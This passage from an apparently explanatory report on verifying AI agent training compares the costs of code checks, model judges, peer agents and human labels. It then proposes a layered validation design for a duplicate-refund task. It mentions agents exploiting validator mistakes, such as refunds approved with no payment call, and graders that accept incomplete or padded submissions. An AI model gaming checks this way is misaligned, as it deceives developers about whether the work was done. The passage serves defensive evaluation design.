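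| Peer agent | Set up safe access, and label a sample | Many model and tool calls | About $31 for the same work that took the experts 86.5 hours |

These figures come from different tasks, so ranking them wouldn't be fair. No published study seems to price all four on the same training run. A rough calculation can still show which costs matter most.

Li and colleagues' ThinkingBox training used 187 tasks and at least 7,200 verdicts. The following figures are assumptions, not results from the study. An expert costs $50 an hour, takes two hours to write and review each task's check, and takes ten minutes to label an attempt. A judge costs three cents per attempt, and people label 100 recent attempts at five points during training.

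| Source of 7,200 verdicts | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| External checks | 187 tasks × $100 | $18,700 |
| Human labels | 7,200 attempts × $8.33 | $60,000 |
| Learned judge, unaudited | 7,200 attempts × $0.03 | $216 |
| Learned judge, audited | $216 + 500 labels × $8.33 | $4,383 |

On these assumptions, a check becomes cheaper than human labels after 12 attempts at a task, which GRPO would reach in its second group of eight. It becomes cheaper than the unaudited judge only after more than 3,300 attempts at the same task. Price alone therefore rarely justifies choosing a check over a judge. The reason to pay for a check is that it makes fewer mistakes the agent can exploit.

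Labels account for 95% of the audited judge's cost, so switching to a cheaper judge would save almost nothing. A peer that cost ten times as much as the judge would add about $1,900, which may be worthwhile if the peer catches failures that the judge can't detect. Peer prediction would take more computing time and still need labels to choose the expert.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the software environment, which both the check and a peer need. That cost is small if the shop already has a test copy of its payments system, but it may be the largest one if developers must simulate the whole business.

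AI agents can help build sets of test tasks. Benchmark Factory uses an agent to find suitable code changes, run models on them and fix faults in the resulting tests. One set of about 120 tasks took roughly 960 agent runs to build and another took 2,400, and a person reviewed every set before the company accepted it. Automation can also introduce errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of model-written tests for software repairs were defective and rejected the correct repair.

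### Combining code, models and people

The costs support a layered design in which each validator handles only what cheaper or more reliable ones can't. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends checking for each kind of fault with the simplest mechanism that can detect it. Benchmark Factory follows this rule: it runs tests when a code change comes with them and otherwise uses a model to compare the code.

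For the duplicate refund, the layers could work like this:

1. Code compares the payments database with the required end state. If they differ, the attempt fails and no model can overrule the result.
2. A judge answers the questions that the database can't settle, such as whether the agent told the customer the right amount. It sees the tool record and the correct amount.
3. A peer with read-only access investigates anything that needs a search, such as whether the customer had already complained about the same charge.
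4. People label a random sample of recent attempts. Developers use these labels to measure the other layers and keep them out of the reward.

Requiring every layer to accept an attempt reduces false positives but adds false negatives. If the code wrongly rejects 5% of successes and the judge wrongly rejects 10%, together they could wrongly reject up to 15%.

Code should make the final decision only on facts it can read reliably. *Grading the Grader* (2026) compares ways of checking an agent's written answers to 153 data-analysis tasks. A strict grader that used a simple program to find the answer in the text accepted only 26% of the correct answers. With a better program, it accepted 86%. A more lenient model accepted 97% of the correct answers and none of the 81 wrong ones. For free text, a model could usefully review the answers that code rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000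 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct.

The more attempts humans review, the more likely they are to encounter rare problems. If an exploit appears in 1% of attempts, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one case, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If reviewers find no failures among 100 accepted attempts, up to about 3% of accepted attempts could still be failures.

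The best way to choose the sample depends on its purpose. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by how confident the model was, then estimated its overall accuracy from 200 labels. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 points when they sampled the same number of answers from each group. But a proportional sample contains few rare failures. In an example from Jarmak, 20 of 1,000 items have defects, so a proportional sample of 100 contains only two. Missing one would halve the measured detection rate. A developer looking for exploits should therefore label extra attempts of the kinds that look suspicious, such as refunds the judge approved even though the agent never made a payment call, and give them less weight when estimating overall success.

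Developers can supplement these labels with attempts whose correct verdict they already know, which requires no new human labelling. Shahidi and colleagues gave their grader the engineers' own code for 142 tasks, and it accepted every one. It rejected every submission that contained only comments, code from another task or meaningless padding. When they submitted only half the files from the engineers' change, the grader accepted between 8% and 28% of these incomplete submissions, depending on the set of tasks.
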